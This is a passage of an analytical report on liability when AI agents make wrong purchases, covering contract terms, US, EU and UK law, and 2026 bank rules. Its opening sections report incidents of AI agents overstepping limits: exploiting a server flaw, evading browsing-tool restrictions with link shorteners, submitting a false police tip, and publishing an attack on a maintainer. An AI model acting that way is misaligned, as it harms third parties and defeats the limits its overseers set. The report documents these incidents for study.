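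Agents can also harm third parties. Yao reports that in February a coding agent wrote and published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. The person running the agent had given it broad freedom and hadn't reviewed the post. If the volunteer sued the provider, an indemnity like the one in Anthropic's US terms could pass the cost to the person running the agent.

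Developers have trouble controlling agents even in their own tests. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended action by Claude on real systems. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

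*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website on July 18, suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. In a separate case, Claude submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission, an error that would complete a purchase on a checkout page.

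Anthropic notified the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Anthropic ran the test and had far better access to the records than any customer would. A traveller may have only a day to cancel a wrong ticket. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, but a user's agent needs that access to book flights.

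### Why test scores don't give the error rate in use

Opus 4.6 failed 43% of the tasks in *EComAgentBench*, but the failure rate for real purchases may differ. Researchers choose benchmark tasks hard enough to separate good models from bad ones, and *EComAgentBench* withholds information by design. Real users also ask for simpler things, such as another pack of the same coffee, and stop the agent when they see it going wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since the test. On the other hand, real websites have broken pages, expired logins and surprise fees, which benchmarks rarely include.

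Incident reports have the opposite weakness, because they record failures but not successes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many sessions went well.

Anthropic has published some of the few figures on harm by agents in real use. It examined coding sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a live database. The share was 2.4% where an automatic check approved actions. These are shares of flagged sessions, so the rate across all sessions must be lower unless the flagging misses most of the harm. Users chose how actions were approved, and those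 who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work.

None of this confirms or refutes the 1% error rate assumed for the flight booking, which providers could check against their own records.

### How closely users look before they approve

Most people want to make the final decision on a purchase. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% said they would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete the purchase on its own. Whether making the decision protects them depends on how carefully they make it.

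The best evidence on how users handle approval requests comes from coding agents, which have asked for approval many times a day for years. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless. Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replace one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

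The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they were probably less careful than someone spending their own $900. They also had to understand technical commands, which is harder than noticing that $900 exceeds $500. Anthropic was also arguing for its automatic check. Even so, the result is far from what supervision clauses assume. In the flight example, a confirmation screen had to catch more than about 28% of errors to be a better investment than a software fix.

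Experience seems to change both how much people supervise agents and how they do it. According to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, Anthropic's earlier study of agent autonomy found that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. That is a sensible way to supervise code, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version. It works less well for payments, because the money may be gone by the time something looks unusual.

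Many users stop reviewing an agent's approval requests because the requests are too frequent and contain too little information. User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports of damaged files. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of those, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. Asking users to approve more steps would make the requests even more frequent.

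People also overestimate how well they supervise AI. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 12 people who use AI in everyday tasks, found that participants were often unaware of lapses in their oversight. Such a user might honestly but wrongly tell a court or a bank that they had supervised the agent properly.

### Whether better screens catch more errors

If an agent asks for confirmation only when the work is finished, an early error can spoil every later step, and the user then has to go through the whole history to find it. Seven of the eight participants in an exploratory study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025) disliked agents that work this way. The study treats the timing of checks as a trade-off between the time spent on each review and the time needed to diagnose and redo a failed task. One check just before payment may be enough for a single flight, but on a trip with flights,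 hotels and a hire car, a wrong date in the first booking would carry over into the rest.

Clearer information gives users only limited help in catching an agent's errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People who saw a detailed list of the agent's steps missed small but important errors. The researchers then designed a screen that showed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made, much like the confirmation screen in the flight example. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. The added confidence could do harm if it persuades users to delegate bigger purchases.

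The tasks in that study involved finding answers to questions, so users had to judge whether a fact was right, which is harder than comparing two prices. More encouragingly, Anthropic's data also show that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may engage with a screen when they see it rarely and it describes something they care about in terms they understand. A test with real purchases would be better evidence than either result.

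Anthropic has concluded that, for most users, software does the checking better. In August it made the automatic check the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers, and in October it announced that the same default would extend to most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A subscriber who accepts the default is therefore skipping checks that Anthropic tells them to make in its US consumer terms.

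One safeguard works even when the user isn't watching. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* advises giving an agent a separate account with a limited balance. If the account held $500 and had no overdraft, a $900 payment would fail. A $480 non-refundable ticket would still go through, because the balance limits only how much the agent can spend, not which fare conditions it accepts.

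### What a signed payment record can prove

When checking fails, the user needs evidence. The Conversation's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The retailer records an order from the user's account, the provider records the instruction not to buy, and the payment service records a charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task.

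One problem is that an agent's access often outlasts the instruction it was granted for. The user may have connected the agent to the shop weeks earlier, giving it a digital token that the shop accepts as proof of permission. The token still works, and the shop cannot tell that today's instruction was only to look.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a shared technical standard for purchases by agents, is designed to close this gap with digitally signed records. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that no longer matches the record if anyone alters it. The protocol's records can show what information each participant received. According to The Conversation, a complete system would need a record that ties together the user's account, the agent and the task, limits specific to that task, links between the companies' records, a check before each action,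 and a way to detect later changes.

Suppose the record for the flight contains "refundable, maximum $500" and the airline charges $900. The user can prove that the purchase went beyond the authority they gave, without relying on the provider's word. If the payment service checks the limit before it releases the money, the purchase doesn't go through. Such a record would be a large improvement on a card statement that shows only an amount and the airline's name.

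The record can also count against the user. Before an agent starts, its provider has to translate the request into limits that other companies' systems can enforce, and the user approves the translation. If the user asked for a refundable ticket under $500, but the translation omits "refundable" and the user approves it without noticing, the signed record will show that they authorized any ticket under $500. As with other approval screens, the signature proves that the user's account approved the text but not that anyone read it.

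It also doesn't show why the agent went wrong. If the airline's page hid a fee, the evidence is what the page displayed at the time, but if the agent misread the page, the evidence is in the agent's log of steps, which the provider normally holds. Yao proposes that courts use this log as the main evidence of where the agent departed from its task. A bill introduced in the US Senate in July would require some agents to keep records of their actions, but it doesn't expressly require records that connect the companies involved.

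Even a perfect record would not settle who bears the loss. Wagman warns in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge", and a payment record documents only the authorization to spend. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026), a New York enforcement attorney said at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The head of an identity-verification company told Kiplinger that banks hold the customer who authorized the agent responsible. Given a signed record of a $500 limit and a $900 charge, the attorney and the banks could agree on every fact and still disagree about who should pay.

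## Which terms the law overrides

If an agent buys the wrong ticket for $900, a signed record may prove that the user set a $500 limit, but the user gets the money back only if the law provides a claim and the provider's terms don't defeat it. US courts enforce most standard terms that a consumer had a chance to read. In the EU and the UK, far more of the clauses that protect providers are void. Even there, the user may find it easier to recover a month's subscription fee than the $900.

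### Blanket assent and unconscionability

The American position goes back to Karl Llewellyn, the law professor who led the drafting of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind most US sales law. Llewellyn accepted that nobody specifically agrees to a clause they haven't read. As Hillman and Rachlinski (2002) explain in *Standard-Form Contracting in the Electronic Age*, he thought consumers agree to the few terms they discussed, to the general kind of deal, and to any other term on the form that is "not unreasonable or indecent". He called agreement to these other terms blanket assent, and it didn't extend to a clause that gutted the discussed terms.

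The flight buyer and the provider agreed on a price of $20 a month for a service that can book travel. A clause that makes the user responsible for everything the agent does arguably defeats the purpose of that deal, because it leaves the user with no enforceable promise that a booking will match the request. The provider would reply that it sold a general-purpose assistant cheaply, warned that the assistant makes mistakes, and that an agent which gets 99 out of 100 bookings right is worth having without a guarantee. Under blanket assent, the provider's argument is probably stronger, since its clause is standard in the industry.

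Courts override unfair terms mainly through the doctrine of unconscionability, which lets them refuse to enforce a term that is grossly unfair. Following the legal scholar Arthur Leff, they distinguish unfairness in how the parties made the contract, such as fine print or incomprehensible wording, from unfairness in what it contains. Courts generally require both, though some have accepted one if it was especially strong. In 1998 a New York court struck down part of a computer maker's arbitration clause that required customers to pay $4,000 in advance and refunded only half if they won. A liability cap of twelve months' fees is much less extreme than that clause. Hillman and Rachlinski found courts generally unwilling to use the doctrine against terms that merely favoured the business heavily.

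The flight buyer has two other arguments. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of US contract law that courts often follow, a term is not part of the contract if the business had reason to believe that the customer would have refused the whole deal had they known about it. That is hard to show for a $20 subscription, given Marotta-Wurgler's finding that people who opened one-sided software licences were no less likely to buy. The related doctrine of reasonable expectations is easier to satisfy, but courts have mostly used it against insurers. Iowa's highest court, for instance, made an insurer pay for a burglary although the policy required visible marks of forced entry on the outside of the building. A provider that advertises an agent for booking travel and then disclaims wrong bookings in its terms has acted similarly, but a court might not extend the doctrine to it.

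The American Law Institute spent more than ten years on a restatement for consumer contracts, which it published in 2024. McCoy, an adviser to the project, describes the drafting in *Inflection Points in the Drafting of the Restatement of Consumer Contracts* (2025). The restatement's main drafters included Ben-Shahar and Marotta-Wurgler, whose work had led them to regard disclosure as nearly useless. Early drafts would therefore have let courts review any term that didn't influence a substantial number of buyers, however prominently the business displayed it. They would have exempted terms that did influence buyers, on the theory that competition keeps those terms fair.

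State attorneys general and consumer groups objected that the draft would require a customer to produce costly expert evidence that a term had no influence, while business groups expected more litigation. In the final version, standard terms bind a consumer who had reasonable notice of them and a reasonable opportunity to read them. In exchange, consumer advocates won a section under which courts may refuse to enforce even a clear term if it conflicts with reasonable expectations that the business's own promises created. The flight buyer's best evidence would then be the provider's advertising. McCoy still doubts that the Restatement will bring injured consumers meaningful relief.

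Expectations are also a weak standard if courts look only at what people currently expect, because people get used to harsh terms. Dagan, Gergen and Heller (2026), in *Liberal Consumer Contract Law*, criticize the Restatement for this empirical approach. They want courts to apply the doctrine normatively, which would mean deciding what a consumer is entitled to expect.

### Whether the user can undo the purchase

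The flight buyer might prefer to cancel the ticket rather than make a claim against the provider. Whether a ticket bought by software binds the buyer depends first on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that 49 US states have adopted. Under section 14, two pieces of software can form a contract even if no person was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. The agent and the airline's booking system therefore made a valid contract even though the user was not following the purchase.

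The Act's drafters regarded such software as a tool and thought that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They had in mind programs that only follow preset instructions, such as a factory's system for reordering parts. They also foresaw machines that could learn and act autonomously, and left courts free to interpret the definition differently if such machines arrived. A court could do so for AI agents, but it would then have to decide who bought the ticket, if not the user.

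Stern and Greenwood think section 10 already gives users a way out. In their reading, customers can reverse a purchase if the shopping agent gave them no means to prevent or correct the error, whatever the provider's disclaimers. If they are right, the flight buyer can return the $900 ticket, because the agent paid without showing a confirmation screen. The wording doesn't support this. The Maine Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, one state's enactment of the section, applies only when the mistake is the individual's own and happens while "dealing with the electronic agent of a person". The right was designed for someone who makes a slip on a shop's website:

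| Requirement | User orders five tickets instead of one on the airline's site | User's agent buys the $900 ticket |
|---|---|---|
| A person made the error | Yes | No, the software did |
| That person was dealing with someone else's software | Yes, the airline's | No, the agent dealt with the airline's site |
| The other side's software gave no chance to prevent or correct it | Only if the site had no confirmation page | Only if the site had no confirmation page |
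| The person gives prompt notice, returns the goods and keeps no benefit | Possible | Possible, if the user doesn't travel |

The drafters state in their official comments that the right covers only human error and that the rest of the law governs mistakes by the software itself.

A lawyer could try to defend the Stanford reading by treating the AI agent as the provider's software and the user as the person dealing with it. That might help someone who typed "$5,000" instead of "$500" into an agent that never asked for confirmation, but it doesn't help the flight buyer, who typed the correct limit. The remedy also doesn't suit the case, because the user would have to notify the provider and return the ticket to it, even though the airline has the money.

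Stern and Greenwood correctly say that no contract can remove this right, so it is a true mandated term. In practice, it has encouraged sites to add confirmation pages, because a site that has one is safe from cancellation under this rule. When an agent does the shopping, it clicks through that page, and the person the page was meant to protect never sees it.

A less noticed part of section 10 may be more useful. If two parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of any human or machine error the procedure would have caught. Suppose the user and the airline had agreed that the airline would check each purchase against a signed payment record containing the user's limits. If the airline skipped the check and charged $900, it might have to cancel the sale. However, a court could object that the section concerns errors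 in transmission between the parties, and that the agent transmitted its bad choice accurately. The parties can also contract out of this rule, unlike the rule on human mistakes.

That leaves the general law of mistake. Stern and Greenwood explain that one party's mistake can undo a contract only if it concerns a basic assumption, has a material effect that harms that party, and is not a risk that party bears. The other side must also have known or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. Their example is an agent that books a hotel in Paris, France, for a conference in Paris, Texas. If the agent had told the hotel that its guest was coming for a conference in Texas, the hotel might have had reason to know of the mistake. The airline that sold the $900 ticket saw an ordinary purchase at an ordinary fare. Unless the agent had passed on the words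 "refundable only", the airline would have had no reason to suspect a mistake and could probably keep the money.

### Blaming the AI in California

A buyer who can't recover from the airline may bring a claim against the provider instead. The provider might argue that it did nothing wrong because the AI chose the ticket. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, rules out one version of that argument. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)*, lists the state's labour federation as a supporter and the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce as opponents.

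The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The statute expressly preserves every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. In the flight case, the provider would hardly need to blame the machine, because it could still argue that the user's instruction was vague or that the airline's page was misleading. It could also rely on its disclaimer, since a contractual waiver is a separate defence.

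Foreseeability could cause more trouble. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) warns that autonomous systems can behave in ways their developers didn't foresee, which makes liability rules based on foreseeability hard to apply. A provider might therefore argue that it couldn't have foreseen a particular error. That argument would be weak for wrong fares, since providers warn in their own terms that agents may not act as the user intended.

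The statute also applies to users. If an agent damages someone else's property or reputation, the person who ran it can't use the defense that the agent acted on its own. That seems right for the victim. But a user who then sought reimbursement from the provider would face the disclaimer and, under Anthropic's US terms, the indemnity as well.

### What EU law strikes out

The EU's *Unfair Contract Terms Directive* of 1993 applies to consumer terms that the parties didn't negotiate individually. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. The EU's Court of Justice explained how to apply both parts of this test in *Aziz*, a 2013 case about a Spanish mortgage. A national court assesses imbalance by comparing the consumer's position under the term with what it would be under national law without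 the term. It assesses good faith by considering whether a business dealing fairly could reasonably assume that the consumer would have accepted the term in an individual negotiation.

On the second question, a flight buyer who asked for a refundable ticket under $500 would be unlikely to agree, face to face, that the provider will owe nothing if its agent buys something else. The buyer might well agree to bear the cost of giving vague instructions. A clause that makes users responsible for all the agent's actions is vulnerable to being overridden because it covers both cases.

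Pandit and colleagues compared the AI services' contracts with the directive's annex of terms that courts may regard as unfair. They think the warranty disclaimers match an item on clauses that inappropriately limit the consumer's rights when the business performs badly. They see a similar problem in the companies' right to change the service without notice, since another item covers changes made without a valid reason. Pandit and colleagues call these terms only potentially unfair, because matching the annex doesn't by itself make a term unfair and a company might have good reasons for a change. They are firmer about DeepSeek, which applied Chinese law to everyone and so denied European customers their own courts and consumer rights.

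Courts can't review the main subject of a contract for fairness if the business described it in plain language. A provider could therefore defend its terms by arguing that it sells a tool without guarantees, and that "the user is responsible for all actions" describes that product. Pandit and colleagues doubt that the wording is plain enough. Five of the six companies spread their terms over several documents, and most qualified their disclaimers by referring to laws they didn't name.

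As Lombardi (2026) notes in *Regulating AI-powered consumer contracts*, an unfair term does not bind the consumer. The Court of Justice requires national courts to raise unfairness themselves if they have the necessary facts, even if the consumer does not. It also bars them from rewriting an unfair clause to make it fair. A judge who thought a $120 cap unfairly low would have to disregard it and could not raise it to $900, so a provider that sets its cap too low risks having no cap at all.

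Once the clause is gone, the buyer still needs a claim under ordinary national law. In Germany, for example, a party that breaches a contract owes damages unless it shows that it wasn't at fault. A provider could try to show this by proving that it had tested the agent properly and that nobody knows how to remove the last 1% of errors.

The *Digital Content Directive* of 2019 comes closer to guaranteeing quality. It applies to digital services that consumers pay for with money or, in most cases, with personal data. The service must match its description, be fit for the usual purposes of such services, and have the quality a consumer can reasonably expect, given the company's advertising. For a subscription, the company has to prove that the service met this standard while it was running. Placing the burden of proof on the provider makes sense for AI agents because the provider holds the logs.

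An "as is" clause can't override these requirements. The provider can depart from them only if it tells the consumer specifically which feature falls short, and the consumer expressly and separately accepts this when making the contract. A provider could put a box on its sign-up page saying "I accept that the agent may exceed my price limit", and many people would tick it. The rule is still stricter than the American one, since the provider has to name the defect, but it again relies on consumers' attention.

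The buyer may also struggle to prove that the service fell short. If every agent on the market gets one booking in a hundred wrong, the provider can say that this is normal quality. The buyer has a stronger argument if advertising described the agent as respecting spending limits. A buyer who proves the fault has the right to have the service repaired, pay less for it or end the contract. On a $20 subscription, a price reduction might be a few dollars. The directive leaves compensation for the $900 to national law.

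The buyer also can't simply return the ticket, because the EU's usual 14-day right to withdraw from online purchases doesn't cover passenger transport.

### Deleted photos and lost money

A new *Product Liability Directive* applies to products that manufacturers put on the EU market after December 9, 2026. It covers software, including AI, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. No contract can exclude or limit this liability. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses or if the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove. These rules address almost every difficulty the flight buyer has faced so far.

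A user who loses $900 on a ticket has to rely on contract law, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. It compensates people for death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data they don't use for professional purposes. If the same agent had deleted the user's family photos while tidying a folder, and they couldn't be restored free of charge, the user could claim for them whatever the terms said.

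One reason the law treats physical damage and financial loss differently is that physical damage usually stops with the person who suffers it, while one financial error can spread through a chain of businesses that all lose money. That concern hardly applies to a consumer's purchases, because the provider knows the user and the user's spending limit caps the loss in advance. The European Commission proposed a directive to make fault by AI companies easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

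The Commission is preparing a Digital Fairness Act to update consumer law for online services. It held a public consultation in 2025, to which Pandit and colleagues submitted their preliminary findings. Its work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The act cannot bind providers until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text, which usually takes years.

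### The UK's choice between a product and a service

The UK's *Consumer Rights Act 2015* has a fairness test much like the EU's and also bans specific terms. How much these bans help the flight buyer depends on whether an AI agent counts as digital content or as a service.

If the agent is digital content, it must be of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described, even if the company took every care. No contract term can exclude or restrict the company's liability for this. A cap of £100 or six months' fees would not limit a claim that the agent was defective, and the buyer could seek damages for the ticket.

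If the agent is a service, the provider only has to use reasonable care and skill. A company that tested its agent well might meet that standard even if the agent sometimes buys the wrong ticket. The ban on exclusions is also weaker. The company can't exclude liability for carelessness altogether, but it can cap it if the cap passes the fairness test and the customer can recover at least the price of the subscription, rather than the ticket. Parliament wrote these categories with digital content such as downloaded music and services such as plumbing in mind, and an agent that runs on the provider's computers and spends money for the user resembles both. Anthropic's UK terms avoid the question for paying subscribers by preserving rights to satisfactory quality and fitness for purpose in its service.

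The fairness test also applies to shops' terms that ban agents. *Agentic Commerce* (2026), an article by the law firm Balogun Harold, argues that a blanket ban on automated tools might be unfair to a customer who uses one only to compare prices and check out. The firm accepts that shops need to prevent fraud and overloading, and expects courts to ask whether a ban is proportionate. It also notes that some of these terms prohibit "data mining" and "robots", which may not clearly describe an assistant doing what the customer would have done by hand. As of January, the firm knew of no customer who had formally challenged such a ban.

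### A company's chatbot and a user's agent

People often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, as proof that companies are legally responsible for their AI. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death when a chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's policy didn't allow that, and it refused the refund. Air Canada suggested in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website. It found that Air Canada had been careless about the chatbot's accuracy and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

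The decision settles little for the flight buyer. Moffatt was a customer who relied on the seller's chatbot, whereas here the airline is the seller and relied on the buyer's agent. If companies answer for the software they use to deal with others, the same principle suggests that the buyer is responsible to the airline for what the agent did. *Moffatt* is more helpful in a dispute between the buyer and the agent's provider, because the provider, like Air Canada, put faulty software in front of a customer. But Air Canada never showed the tribunal the contract terms it wanted to rely on, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether a disclaimer would have protected the airline. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts.

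UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in 2024 that covers software that buys something unexpected. Unless the parties have agreed on another method, the model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system. Under another provision, the other side can't rely on an action that the user couldn't reasonably have expected, if the other side knew or should have known this. An airline that sold one passenger 100 seats on the same flight might therefore have to refund the money, but one that sold a $900 ticket would not, since it couldn't know the user's limit. The US law of mistake leads to roughly the same results. The model law takes effect only where a legislature adopts it, and it concerns the buyer and seller, so it doesn't affect the provider's disclaimers.

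The main 2026 ruling on consumer agents came in Amazon's suit against Perplexity. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports that in March a federal court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent, which had been logging in to customers' Amazon accounts at their request. The customers' permission wasn't enough without Amazon's. Perplexity's appeal was before the Ninth Circuit in June. The court applied a computer crime statute and had no reason to consider who pays for a wrong purchase.

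PYMNTS also describes a case in which a court let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, a maker of hiring software, on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. That shows some willingness to allow claims against the company that makes the software, not just the customer that uses it. But the applicants had never signed Workday's customer contracts, so those contracts couldn't limit their claims, whereas the flight buyer has accepted the provider's terms.

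### Why few of these questions reach a judge

Even a buyer with a good argument may not find it worth suing. Under OpenAI's or Google's cap, a US buyer could sue for at most $240, against a company that can afford to defend its terms on principle. If the buyer got the cap removed, only $900 would be at stake, and the buyer might need an expert to explain why the agent chose that fare. Lawyers take small claims mainly when they can combine thousands of them in a class action.

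Arbitration clauses often prevent consumers from challenging unfair terms in court. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), customers complained about a charge of about $30 on phones advertised as free. California courts had treated class-action bans in such contracts as unconscionable, but the US Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrides that rule. A state's unconscionability doctrine therefore can't protect consumers from the kind of clause that most often stops them from using it. McCoy observes that the new Restatement takes no position on arbitration and relies on defences that many consumers will never get to raise in court.

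An agent can also agree to such clauses without the user noticing. Cherry, a law professor, recounts how Disney argued that a widower had to arbitrate a claim over his wife's fatal allergic reaction because he had once signed up for a free trial of its streaming service. An agent looking for the cheapest way to complete a task might sign up for several free trials in an afternoon, agreeing to terms each time. Under section 14 of the electronic transactions statute, those contracts can be valid even if the user never hears of them.

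People rarely use arbitration in consumer finance disputes. In a study of six markets, the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, counted about 600 arbitration cases a year, although credit card clauses alone covered as many as 80 million people. In the 1,060 cases filed in 2010 and 2011, arbitrators awarded consumers less than $175,000 in damages, or about $165 per case filed, not counting debt relief and settlements. Only about eight cases a year were disputes over debts of $1,000 or less, the size of the flight buyer's loss, according to the CFPB's fact sheet. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Study* reports that fewer than 7% of cardholders whose contract had an arbitration clause realized that they couldn't sue the card issuer in court.

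Two law professors, Jason Johnston and Todd Zywicki, disputed the regulator's interpretation in a study for the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. They argued that the same data show arbitration to be relatively fair and successful. A low number of arbitration cases is ambiguous, because customers have nothing to arbitrate if their bank refunds them when they complain by phone. AI providers may do the same, but customers have no right to a refund that is at the company's discretion. In 2017 the CFPB issued a rule against using arbitration clauses to block class actions, and Congress overturned it within months.

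A liability cap, like a low rate of claims, weakens a provider's reason to improve its agent. The software fix in the earlier example costs $2 a booking and prevents eight wrong tickets in every thousand bookings. If courts upheld a $240 cap, the fix would save the provider only $1.92 a booking, less than it costs, even if every wronged buyer collected the full $240.

Berman (2020) concludes that because after-the-fact review is weak, consumer groups should press for rules that govern how companies design their contracts before anyone signs. Some such rules already exist for particular transactions, as in US payment law. Public enforcement can also supplement individual suits. In the EU, approved consumer organizations can sue to stop unfair terms and to obtain compensation for groups of consumers. Since April 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which has studied what AI agents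 mean for consumers, has been able to decide for itself that a company broke consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In the US, by contrast, federal enforcement has weakened. *Addressing Mandatory Arbitration in an Age of Federal Dysfunction* (Frankel, 2026) describes the Trump administration's attempts to shut down the CFPB and shrink the federal workforce that used to protect consumers.

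## How US banks rewrote their terms for AI agents in 2026

Federal law limits how much US bank customers can lose when someone takes money from their accounts without permission, and no contract can waive the limit. Customers of AI providers have no such right. In October 2026 several large banks began to block outside AI agents from customers' accounts, and in November some banks wrote terms that make customers responsible for whatever such agents do there. The law probably supports the banks when an agent spends more than its user allowed, but probably not when a thief uses a password that the agent leaked. Citi's new terms hold the customer responsible in both cases.

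### From shutting agents out to making customers pay

Meta launched a personal assistant called Muse in September. On October 13, CNBC reported that JPMorgan Chase was blocking Muse and other outside agents from direct access to accounts, according to *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), a Korean news report on the banks' terms. Bank of America told CNBC the next day that it was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi likewise didn't let third-party agents log in or carry out transactions, though customers could still give certain data-sharing services read-only access.

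PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported that by October 19, four of the biggest US banks were turning away agents that used a customer's login. Agents could view accounts but couldn't move money on their own. On October 27, Bank of America also asked customers not to share their bank passwords with AI assistants.

In November the banks turned to liability. PNC changed its terms on November 18. That week Citi added a section on third-party AI agents to its online agreement, and Citizens warned customers by email that they were responsible for everything an AI assistant did. Wells Fargo's revised agreement took effect on November 24.

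Although Citi had said it didn't admit agents, its new section governs who pays when one gets through. Some agents will get through because one that types in a customer's username and password can be hard to distinguish from the customer.

### The banks' clauses

In the new Section H of its agreement, Citi (2026) cautions customers against using any third-party agent. It defines an agent as software that takes "autonomous, semi-autonomous, or non-autonomous action" for the customer, which is broad enough to include a simple program that pays the same bill every month. Once a customer gives an agent their login, Citi treats "any access and actions taken by the agent as authorized by You". It also treats anyone else's actions as authorized if they use credentials that were "further shared, leaked, or otherwise distributed".

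The customer is also responsible when the agent misinterprets an instruction, does something unintended or exceeds its authority. Citi accepts no obligation to investigate, even if the agent's actions "conflict with any prompts or other instructions". A flight buyer with a signed payment record of the $500 limit could therefore prove what they asked for and still have no claim under the agreement.

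Citi makes an exception where "applicable law" provides otherwise, but only in the sentence on the agent's own errors, not in the one on leaked credentials. Federal law overrides both sentences, so the difference shouldn't matter in court, though it could discourage a customer from complaining after a theft.

Wells Fargo describes its change more mildly in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), a summary for customers. It says requests that come through a third-party AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you", and the bank reserves the right to block such tools. 송 reports that the terms also treat transactions as authorized even if the customer didn't want or intend them.

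That wording is older than the dispute over agents. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), in effect from May 21, already applied it to people whom a customer allows to use an account. The agreement counts all transactions by those people as authorized, "including those you did not want or intend". Before its November change, Citizens Bank's *Citizens Digital Terms and Conditions* likewise held a customer who shared a password responsible for the other party's payments "even if that third-party exceeds your authorization".

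When an AI agent overspends, the banks apply the same rule they already applied to spouses and bookkeepers. Citi's position on leaked credentials is not entirely new either, because Section I of the same agreement already treats any access with the customer's credentials as authorized, whoever is using them. Section H now warns customers who use AI agents that this applies to them.

### How federal law limits the loss

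The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers debit card payments, cash withdrawals and online transfers from consumer accounts, and Regulation E contains the detailed rules. Neither covers business accounts or most wire transfers. Citi's agreement also applies to sole proprietors and small businesses, whose protection depends much more on its terms.

Under the Act, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The Act excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access, unless the consumer has notified the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized. Wells Fargo defines means of access to include a username and password.

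The CFPB's official interpretation applies the exclusion to a relative or co-worker who exceeds the authority they were given. The consumer is fully liable for that person's transfers until the bank receives notice. *AI in banking*, an article by Backbase, which sells software to banks, gives the example of a friend who borrows a card to buy a sandwich and buys a Tesla instead. The bank doesn't have to refund the Tesla. But a consumer isn't considered to have given a card or password to a thief who got it by fraud or robbery, so the thief's transfers are unauthorized.

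The customer's share of the loss depends on how quickly they report the theft. Suppose a thief steals a password and takes $200 within two business days of the customer learning of it. If nobody stops the thief, he takes another $700 the following week.

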